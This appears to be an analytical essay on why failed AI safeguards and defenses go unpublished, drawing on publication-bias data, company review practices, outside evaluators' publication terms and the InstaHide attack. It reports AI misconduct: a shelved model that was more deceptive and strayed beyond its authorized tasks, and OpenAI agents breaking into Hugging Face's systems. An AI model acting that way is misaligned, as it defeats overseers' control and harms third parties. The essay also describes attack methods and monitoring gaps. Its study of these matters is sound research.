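*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed a complete list of studies from the archive of TESS, a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of Americans. Researchers compete for a place, and in the later years reviewers accepted about 23% of proposals. The experiments also had to be large enough to detect the effect being tested. A null result from TESS is therefore unlikely to come from a study that was badly planned or too small.

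TESS ran 249 experiments between 2002 and 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for papers based on each one and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They could establish both the result and the publication outcome for 221 studies. In 41% of these, the data supported all or most of the hypotheses (a strong result), in 37% the results were mixed, and in 22% all or most of the hypotheses failed (a null result).

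Researchers published about 60% of the studies with strong results, half of those with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results. Most of the unpublished null results never reached a journal because nobody wrote a paper about them. This happened with 65% of the null studies, compared with roughly 5% of the studies with strong results.

Once researchers had written a paper, its result made little difference to whether it was published. They wrote up 35% of null results and published 20% of all null results, so nearly 60% of the written papers were published. The rate for strong results was a little over 60%, and Franco and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. Most of the null results that went unpublished were therefore lost before they reached a journal.

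Publishing some of the failures doesn't help much if readers don't know what share they are seeing. In the invented example from the first section, 63.5 of 100 defenses passed a static test and 36.5 failed. If authors published 60% of the passes and 20% of the failures, readers would see about 38 passes and 7 failures, a pass rate of 84%. A reader who knew the test's error rates and assumed that 84% of all defenses passed would calculate that 68% of them work, when in the example only 10% do.

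Nobody knows whether AI researchers behave like the TESS researchers. Franco and colleagues expect publication bias elsewhere in the social sciences to be at least as bad, because researchers who worked to win a place in TESS have more reason than most to publish. An abandoned AI defense may have taken only a few days of computing, and researchers can change it and test it again the same afternoon, so they probably never think of many failures as finished studies. On the other hand, AI researchers face one less obstacle to publishing because they can post a paper online without a journal's approval.

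Failures also appear to go unreported in research that uses machine learning to solve equations about fluids. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles in this area. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak versions of those methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish when machine learning performs worse.

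### Why authors don't write up their failures

Nobody seems to have asked researchers who build AI defenses why they leave failures unpublished. The available evidence on reasons for not publishing comes from other fields and from essays by AI researchers. Franco and colleagues had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen believed that a null result couldn't be published, even when they found it interesting. Nine had given the paper a lower priority and turned to other projects. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using data from smaller and less representative samples.

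Writing up a failure takes time away from the next project. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, give this as one reason negative results in science stay unpublished, along with rejection and a lack of citations. One good attack is enough to show that a version of a defense fails, but to show that the idea behind it fails, researchers must also build and tune the obvious variants, which takes about as much work as a successful paper would have.

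Researchers can expect little credit for publishing failures. Lee doubts that new places to publish them would change much unless hiring and promotion committees also counted them as achievements. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports a survey by the publisher Springer Nature with 11,069 responses, in which 64% of respondents chose preventing duplicate work as a reason to share null results. But that benefit goes to other researchers, while the author has to write up the result.

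Many authors also expect reviewers to want something new and positive, but the evidence that reviewers reject null results is weaker than this belief suggests. Besides their own data, Franco and colleagues cite studies of medical registries and conference abstracts that consistently found little or no bias among editors. Those findings are limited because authors may have submitted only their most interesting null results. AI conferences could also be different. Carlini, in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* (2020), writes that basically any paper claiming strong results against every kind of attacker is wrong, and would rather see authors do something incremental and do it well. An author who follows that advice has a less exciting claim to show reviewers.

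Researchers may also leave a failure unreported because they are unsure what caused it, and this reason is the most specific to engineering. A defense may fail because of a bad idea, a bug in the code or poor training of the model. Lee sorts failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with negative results, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. Lee considers sound negative results almost always informative, but thinks a flawed method is worth reporting only if other people are likely to make the same mistake.

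*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) shows how easily a failure can be blamed on the wrong cause. It describes a deepfake detector with extra components that analyze an image's frequencies, meaning how coarse or fine its patterns are. The detector at first seemed to do worse than its competitor, but the deficit disappeared when its developers changed how they trained it. A paper reporting the first result would have blamed the design for a training problem. When the developers then trained the detector with and without the extra components in the same way, the components brought no detectable gain. That second result is a real negative, at least for this design, and establishing it took careful controls.

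Such doubts give researchers a respectable reason not to report a failed defense. They can believe that the idea is sound and the next version will work, and sometimes they will be right. They can also keep adjusting the defense until a version passes. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) lists ways researchers turn negative results into positive ones, including selective reporting, changes of method and reinterpretation after the fact. This is especially easy with a defense, because if it fails against one set of attacks, researchers can report its results against another. Readers of the finished paper can't tell how many versions were tried before it.

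(Authors who work for a company may also need its permission to publish.)

Even published failures may be hard to find. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, cites evidence that negative findings are less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords, which are the fields that literature searches cover. Lee thinks the file drawer used to be a sensible response to this problem, because finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. Language models can now search huge numbers of records quickly, so Lee argues that failures have become worth publishing. This makes sense for readers, but better search can't find results that were never written up, as was the case for most null results in the TESS data. Lee also warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current underreporting.

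### Why breaking someone else's defense is easier to publish

A researcher who breaks a famous defense and one whose own defense fails may both have learned that a certain method doesn't stop a certain attack, but probably only the first can publish the result. This is partly because of what readers believed beforehand. Many people think a well-known defense works, and some may be relying on it, so an attack that beats it changes their minds. Readers had no opinion of a defense that failed in private, and if nine ideas in ten fail, as in the invented example, most would have guessed that this one did too.

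An attack is also easier to check than a failed defense. As Zhang (2026) points out in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, an attack only has to show that some failure exists. A skeptical reviewer can run it and see it work. Authors who report that their own defense failed are claiming that no reasonable version of it would have worked, and a reviewer can always ask whether they tried hard enough.

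Unpublished failures are still useful, but mainly to the few people about to try the same thing. The author usually doesn't know who those people are, and they don't know there is a failure to ask about.

Breaking a published defense doesn't always bring much reward either. Carlini described a 2024 attack that required changing a single line of code, and called it too simple to be interesting. Carlini estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defenses, and found it "wild" that dozens weren't racing to do it. Carlini offered to buy dinner for whoever was first to break the next such defense at a leading security conference. An attack paper needs a technique or finding that other researchers can use, and a simple bug in an evaluation offers neither. Some published defenses may therefore go unrefuted because breaking them is too easy to earn a publication.

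### Does the field reward attacks too much?

Zhang argues that the field of AI security rewards attacks too much and defenses too little. The main evidence is a count of the papers cited in 16 reviews from security research. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers about attacks and 518 about defenses, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. Zhang could calculate the same ratio for 15 of another 21 surveys, and it averaged 2.15.

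The balance varies greatly between conferences. These are the ratios in Zhang's count for some of the leading ones:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |

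Zhang gives several reasons for the imbalance. Every new model or product gives attackers something new to break, which makes it easier for them to meet the demand for novelty. A defense has to work across many models and attackers without making the system slower or less useful, and it may weaken some other protection. Some defenses need new hardware or changes to a running product, which university researchers can rarely make. Companies can make these changes but have little reason to publish the details.

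Another complaint is about how researchers test attacks. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model, and each sends in only its model updates and keeps its data private. A gradient inversion attack tries to reconstruct the private data from an update. Such attacks often work best when the device computed the update from a single example, because an update computed from many examples blends them together. An attack paper can report that favorable case, while researchers proposing a defense have to show that it works in broader and more realistic ones. Zhang also cites reviews that found weak controls in studies of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. As a result, Zhang argues, the literature makes threats look worse than they are in practice.

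The complaint about favorable conditions is well supported for these kinds of attack, but it applies less well to those in the previous section. Their conditions also favored the attacker, but this was deliberate, and the attacks mostly stayed within threat models that the defenses were supposed to withstand.

The paper counts are weaker evidence because they depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 1.40 attacks per defense. Leaving out just one review, on attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker can't see (172 attacks, 5 defenses), lowers the ratio to 1.10, while leaving out just the one on mathematically certified defenses (19 attacks, 162 defenses) raises it to 1.92. Zhang argues that the pattern doesn't come from a few outliers, since 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defenses. But 16 coin tosses produce 11 or more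 heads about one time in ten. Zhang also acknowledges that citations in reviews reflect what the reviewers chose to discuss, not everything researchers have produced.

Even a reliable ratio of attack papers to defense papers wouldn't show how much effort goes into defenses. If researchers tried equal numbers of each, and defenses failed more often, publishing only successes would by itself produce more attack papers. Unpublished failures may therefore explain part of the imbalance.

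Zhang considers two objections. One is that a field has to understand its threats before it can defend against them, so a large number of attack papers may be healthy. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for long-studied ones such as adversarial examples, and notes that the gap between attacks and defenses widened between 2017 and 2022 as the field matured. The other is that plenty of defenses exist on paper but the engineering to put them to use is missing. Zhang grants that this may be true in some areas, but answers that methods known only inside companies don't help the field learn what works.

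The evidence in the previous section raises a third objection. Zhang writes that reviewers hold defenses to a stricter standard, which few can meet. Yet reviewers at ICLR 2018 accepted seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients, and many of the twelve broken by Nasr and colleagues had been tested on little more than fixed lists of attacks. Many defenses are published without meeting the strict standard they face once somebody tries to break them. Simply rewarding defense papers more could therefore make matters worse by giving researchers another reason to publish whatever passes an easy test. Zhang asks for more realistic evaluation but doesn't say which incentives would bring it about.

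### Missing results on both sides

Unpublished failures of defenses make defenses look better than they are, but other gaps in the record make them look weaker. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on testing language models, note that researchers like to publish new attacks that succeed, but may never report failed attacks or the effort spent on tuning them. Developers have the opposite incentive when they report on their own models, and may leave out attacks they never ran or results that are awkward to disclose. Among ten models, Ulurmak and Kurban found a published attack success rate for a single attempt for seven, but a rate for 100 attempts for only two.

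Papers tend to report an attack's success rate only for the configuration (the wording or settings) that worked best, which can both overstate and understate the risk. Suppose one wording gets a model to answer 40 of 100 forbidden requests, and a second gets it to answer 30, of which 20 are new. The paper would report 40%, which is more than an attacker would get with the second wording alone but less than the 60% they would get by trying both. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that in two families of jailbreaks, the best configuration failed on some requests where others succeeded. A developer who fixes only the failures counted in the reported figure will leave the others unfixed.

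We can't assume that these biases cancel out, because nobody knows how large they are. They also affect the answers to different questions. If ten teams attack a defense and only one succeeds, the defense is broken, and publishing the nine failures wouldn't change that. But it would show that the defense is hard to break, which matters to a company deciding whether it is worth having.

If all ten teams fail and none of them publishes, readers can't tell the defense from one that nobody has ever tried to break.

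## What do AI companies publish about safeguards that fail?

The largest AI companies probably know more than anyone else about which safeguards fail, because they can test their own products at any time and see real attacks as they happen. Some have published embarrassing results about their own methods. But researchers at these companies need permission to publish, and current and former employees describe papers that managers blocked or delayed. Outsiders have no list of those papers.

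### Publication review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Their sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now had to convince several people that a paper deserved publication, and the company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

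*Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz's summary of the newspaper's report, mentions two papers that DeepMind allegedly blocked. One compared Google's Gemini unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind stopped that kind of paper to avoid seeming hostile. If both accounts are right, DeepMind withheld bad news about a competitor's product as well as Google's own. People who relied on ChatGPT would have had good reason to want the second paper.

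According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to do so. The company also argued that its new process avoids wasted work by telling researchers early what they can publish, and said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. On vulnerabilities, it cited its policy of giving a product's maker time to fix a flaw before publication. That policy would explain why a paper was delayed, but not why it was blocked. The number of papers published also does little to answer the complaint, which was about which papers are missing.

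The evidence is weaker than the amount of coverage suggests, because the many outlets that retold the story all relied on one Financial Times report. Its sources also had reasons to be unhappy. One said that being unable to publish is a "career killer" for a researcher.

Losing such people hurts the company and might in time make it more open. The research firm Zeki Data found that DeepMind's share of hires among researchers and advanced engineers in its home region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. It also coincided with very large pay offers from rivals, so it is unclear how much of the decline the rules caused.

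### Conflicting accounts from OpenAI

Named current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of its safety publishing. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, replied that the company does publish most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that collects these accounts, also quotes Gao's warning that an average colleague might feel more pressure than Gao does.

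French-Owen and Gao disagree less than they seem to. French-Owen saw most of the safety staff working on practical risks, including prompt injection, and Gao thinks most of the unpublished work is of that kind. Both accounts therefore place the gap in publication in the area where failed safeguards would turn up. Gao and Adler disagree more clearly, although both could be describing their own projects correctly if the review varied by project.

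According to the essay, a former policy researcher said that approval had come to involve more steps over the years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Writing about OpenAI's economists in *AI Politics 13*, Saunders attributes a similar rule to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from the economists' research, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* recounts that two or more staff members reportedly resigned over this. A year earlier, Miles Brundage, the head of policy research, had left because the publishing constraints had "become too much".

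Nobody has shown that OpenAI applies the same rule to safeguards as to job losses. If it did, the effect would be large, because a broken safeguard is a problem without a solution until someone repairs it. Some are never repaired, and other developers would most need to hear about those.

### Commercial motives, lack of time and real hazards

*On closed-door AI safety research* states with confidence that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves. It is much more tentative about why, but suggests that ordinary causes, such as lack of time, probably explain most of it.

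AI companies have several commercial reasons to keep safeguard results private. A company may want a reputation as the only safe one. It may have found a protection that works but costs too much to run, and publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. Admitting to an unsolved problem also looks bad. There is some evidence of such motives among makers of self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues studied why these companies are reluctant to share crash data, and the people they interviewed described safety knowledge as a private competitive edge. Crash data are records of failure, so the parallel is fairly close, but the study doesn't show that AI companies think the same way.

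Lack of time may explain more of what goes unpublished. Gao guesses that OpenAI values putting things into its products far more than writing papers about them. A prominent Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that not everything was published. Another Anthropic researcher later said that staff were "generally very free to publish", and that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. Franco and colleagues found something similar among social scientists, most of whose null results never became papers.

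Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard, so the essay leaves jailbreaks out of its complaint. It also mentions two less obvious hazards. A preliminary result can cause a false alarm, which makes people less willing to believe the next alarm. Documents about AI systems misbehaving may also end up in the training data of later models, which could learn to behave that way.

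When a safeguard in a running product fails, all of these reasons may apply at once, so outsiders can't tell from a company's silence which one was decisive. But some of the reasons justify more silence than others. The hazard comes mainly from publishing the attack itself, much less from publishing how often it succeeded. Anthropic published success rates for prompt injection against Claude Fable 5.1 without releasing a working attack. Attackers can still learn from a high rate where to try, so publishing it carries some risk. The hazard also shrinks once the company has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the product, but the embarrassment remains. If a company still withholds even the success rate after a fix, the likelier explanations are commercial interest or lack of time, though an outsider can rarely tell which.

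Companies can also share a failure without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This may well spare them some duplicated work and prevent some attacks, but it doesn't help academic researchers or a smaller company that is deciding which safeguard to buy.

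### Negative results that companies have published

One of the most useful negative results from a company came from Google DeepMind itself, in March 2025, shortly before the Financial Times story. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a tool for making sense of what happens inside a language model. As the model reads a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, its activations. These are hard to interpret because a single number takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations *x* as a much longer list *z* and then rebuilds *x* from it. In the basic version,

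*z* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*) and *x̂* = *Bz* + *b*,

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training looks for the *A*, *a*, *B* and *b* that minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding *x*. The second pushes most entries of *z* to zero, so that only a few are active for any word. Researchers hoped that each entry, called a feature, would correspond to one recognizable concept. If one feature stood for harmful intent, for example, a developer could monitor it and block any request that activated it.

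The DeepMind team tested this hope by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of jailbreaks missing from the training examples. For comparison they used a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which checks whether a weighted sum of the raw activations exceeds a threshold. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit its training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap.

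The team also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations *x̂* instead of the originals. It also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, apparently because the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the task required. The team did find one use for the features, spotting misleading patterns in their dataset. They decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and published their reasons.

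The researchers dropped their own idea and wrote it up anyway, with a strong comparison and an attempt to rescue the method. Other laboratories were working on the same tool, so the result could save them time. Publishing it probably did Google little harm, because the tool wasn't a selling point of Gemini.

Google has also published failures closer to its products. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which announced a white paper on prompt injection, acknowledged that defenses which did well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. The same announcement also reported an improvement, calling Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date". Google researchers also helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke the company's Model Armor.

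Anthropic's published failures include results on alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well of its own accord. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on older Claude models and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases much like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

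The failed version has the same weakness as a defense developed against a fixed list of attacks. If Anthropic had run only the one test, the training on similar cases would have looked successful. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment is broad and harder to check than an experiment, but it is surprisingly blunt for a company to publish about a method it depends on.

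In September 2026, OpenAI set up a regular, voluntary channel for reporting misalignment in its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior the company had seen in its models over the previous six months. The reports don't include how many other cases OpenAI knew about, so readers can't calculate a rate from them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and published the results, VentureBeat reported. A company can apparently publish a competitor's weaknesses without causing a conflict, at least when both agree beforehand.

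Most of these published failures concern a research tool, an older model or a safeguard that the company had already improved on. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 are an exception. The pattern could arise because companies publish only failures that do them little harm, or because they want to avoid helping attackers and so write more freely about old models than about new ones.

### The shelved model

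In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI had already slowed the Astra line in August by pausing some of its work. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns.

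OpenAI deserves some credit for the September decision, since it gave up a planned release and said why. But it seems to have published little more than the decision and the general kind of failure. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know which tests the model failed, how often it misbehaved, what result would have been good enough, and how OpenAI's earlier models scored on the same tests.

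The most important comparison is between GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that OpenAI had already released. If Astra was much worse, the tests caught a bad model before anyone could use it. If it was about as good and failed because the company had raised its standards, some of the models that people were using at the time might have failed too. OpenAI did say in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

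The gap exists because companies usually publish test results in a system card, which comes out with the model. A shelved model isn't released, so there is no obvious occasion to publish its results. The public therefore sees the scores of models that passed but hears little about the models with the worst scores. This is another case of the file drawer problem. Other researchers can rebuild an abandoned defense from a description and test it themselves, but they can't rebuild a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

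OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Scores for both models on the same tests would show how much had improved, and they would hardly help an attacker, since the public can't use the older model. OpenAI could reasonably keep its exact test cases secret, because published cases could end up in training data and later models might learn to pass them without behaving any better. This argument for secrecy doesn't apply to the scores.

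Even when a company releases a model, its safety report may be late or incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported on a letter in which British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" over the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They complained that the report gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. DeepMind said it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments.

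### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems might publish failures that the company does not, but their contracts can limit what they publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators at the time. Evaluators could publish their work for noncommercial purposes only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing, so OpenAI could block publication. The company said that it reviewed the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

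The same excerpts treat everything an evaluator learns from an unreleased model as confidential. A model counts as unreleased if the public still can't use it when the evaluator wants to publish. For most models this only means waiting for the launch. For a shelved model the launch never comes, so an evaluator bound by these terms would need OpenAI's permission to publish any result at all. (One excerpt lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets.)

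OpenAI seems to have used these powers lightly in at least one case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on GPT-5 in 2025. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what had been removed from it: details about a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. That is reassuring about GPT-5, but if OpenAI had refused to approve a report, there would have been no public list of redactions.

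Both companies offered better terms in the fall of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would get access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

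A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In its principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication.

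The details differ between the four. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

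*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask for redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results on such models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings.

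| Arrangement | Can the company veto the report? | What it can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements in 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Anything confidential, including all results on unreleased models |
| Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | No | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, November 2026 | No | Confidential information, and statements by staff that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
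| OpenAI with Transluce, November 2026 | Not as a whole | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Under these terms, METR has the strongest publication rights at Anthropic, though much will depend on what Anthropic considers narrow. OpenAI's new terms are also clearly better than its old ones. The rule about internal-only models is the most serious remaining restriction, because it would cover a shelved model. If Transluce had tested GPT-6.1 Astra under these terms, it could have told the committee exactly what went wrong but could not have told the public anything.

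Redactions do less damage if an evaluator can read the missing text and comment on it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limits as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. METR had already read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and publicly assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them (METR, 2026). For a later review, METR read five passages left out of the public version of another risk report. Readers still had to trust METR's account of the passages, but METR had less reason than Anthropic to play down a problem.

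Evaluators can also report on several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

Through its access to OpenAI's systems, METR found gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR reported the gaps in October 2026, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

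Evaluators with complete freedom to publish still can't report on what they never got to see. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, then investigated. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and given the two organizations data from only one week of the incident.

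The November agreements have limits of this kind too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

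OpenAI decides whether to grant each of Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

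## What happens when authors are told their defense is broken?

Once an outsider has published an attack on a defense, the defense's authors can no longer keep the failure to themselves, but they can still dispute the attack, change the defense or go on promoting it. Most of these exchanges take place in private emails, but two cases have enough dated documents to show what happened. In 2020 a scheme for protecting private images won a $50,000 prize a month after its authors had received a paper that broke it. In 2024 a leading security conference published a defense against adversarial examples that anyone could break by changing one line of its test code.

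### How InstaHide disguised images

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model on all their patients' scans without showing each other the scans, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct an image from the model updates that the hospitals share. Of the known defenses, computing on encrypted data was extremely slow, and differential privacy, which adds measured amounts of noise during training, cut accuracy on a standard set of small color photographs from about 95% to 72%. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed disguising the images and training on the disguised versions in the usual way. Accuracy stayed at about 91%.

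The disguise has two steps. InstaHide first blends *k* images into one, using random weights that add up to 1. In the version its authors consider safer, two of the images are private and the rest come from a large public collection. It then goes through the blend and flips the sign of each pixel value with probability one half. (The values are centered on zero, so about half are negative to begin with.) In symbols,

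*x̃* = σ ∘ (λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + λ₃*p*₁ + … + λₖ*p*ₖ₋₂),

where the *x*'s are private images, the *p*'s public ones and the λ's the weights. σ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. InstaHide disguises every image afresh on each pass through the training data and never reuses the random choices, which its authors compare to a one-time key. An attacker who tried to guess the public images in a blend would face about 10⁷ candidates for each, or 10¹⁴ combinations when *k* is 4.

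Huang and colleagues themselves showed that blending alone wasn't safe. If the same private image goes into many blends, an attacker can find the blends that resemble each other and average them, which makes the shared image stand out from the others. The scheme's security therefore depended on the sign flips.

Flipping signs at random hides no more than leaving the signs out. Suppose three pixels of a blend have the values 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7, and the flips turn them into −0.2, −0.5 and 0.7. Anyone who sees the result can drop the minus signs and get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Anyone who has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 can choose each sign by coin toss and produce disguised pixels with the same probabilities as the original method. Each version can be made from the other, so they contain the same information about the blend. Huang and colleagues say this in a footnote.

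The two versions look very different to a person, though. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) shows both versions of a picture of a cat. The one with random signs looks like noise, but the one with absolute values is still clearly a cat. Carlini suspects that a paper proposing to protect images by taking absolute values would have attracted little attention.

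Huang and colleagues did test the sign flips. They trained a network to guess the original signs, and it corrected only about half of the flipped ones. About a quarter of all pixels still had the wrong sign, which was enough to defeat the attacks they knew. But these tests assumed that an attacker would need to recover the original signs.

### The challenge and the attack

The InstaHide team invited others to break the scheme, which many defense authors never do. In *InstaHide Challenge*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) published 5,000 images, made by disguising each of 100 private images 50 times with *k* set to 6. They asked people to recover the originals and promised to list successful attacks on a public leaderboard.

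Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke InstaHide in three stages. First, they took the absolute value of every pixel, which removed the sign flips. Next, they trained a neural network to tell whether two disguised images shared a private original. It was right 91% of the time, or 96% when it could compare an image with four others from the same group, which was accurate enough to sort the 5,000 images by original. Finally, they searched for the 100 originals that best explained all the blends, treating the public images as noise. They could get most of the weights from the labels, because InstaHide blends the labels with the same weights as the images.

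The recovered pictures looked nearly identical to the originals. According to Carlini, the attack took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which cost less than $20 to rent.

The team also found a flaw in how the challenge had been built. Its signs came from an ordinary random number generator, and anyone who has seen enough of its output can work out the rest. That let the team undo the sign flips exactly, for about $4 of computing. If the InstaHide team had published absolute values instead, this second attack couldn't have recovered the signs.

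Most of the dates below come from Carlini's account.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Huang and colleagues present InstaHide at the conference ICML |
| November 3 | Carlini's team sends them a draft of the attack paper |
| November 8–10 | Carlini's team submits a solution to the challenge, based on the random number flaw, and then the code |
| November 11–12 | The InstaHide authors publish a reply and ask questions about the attack |
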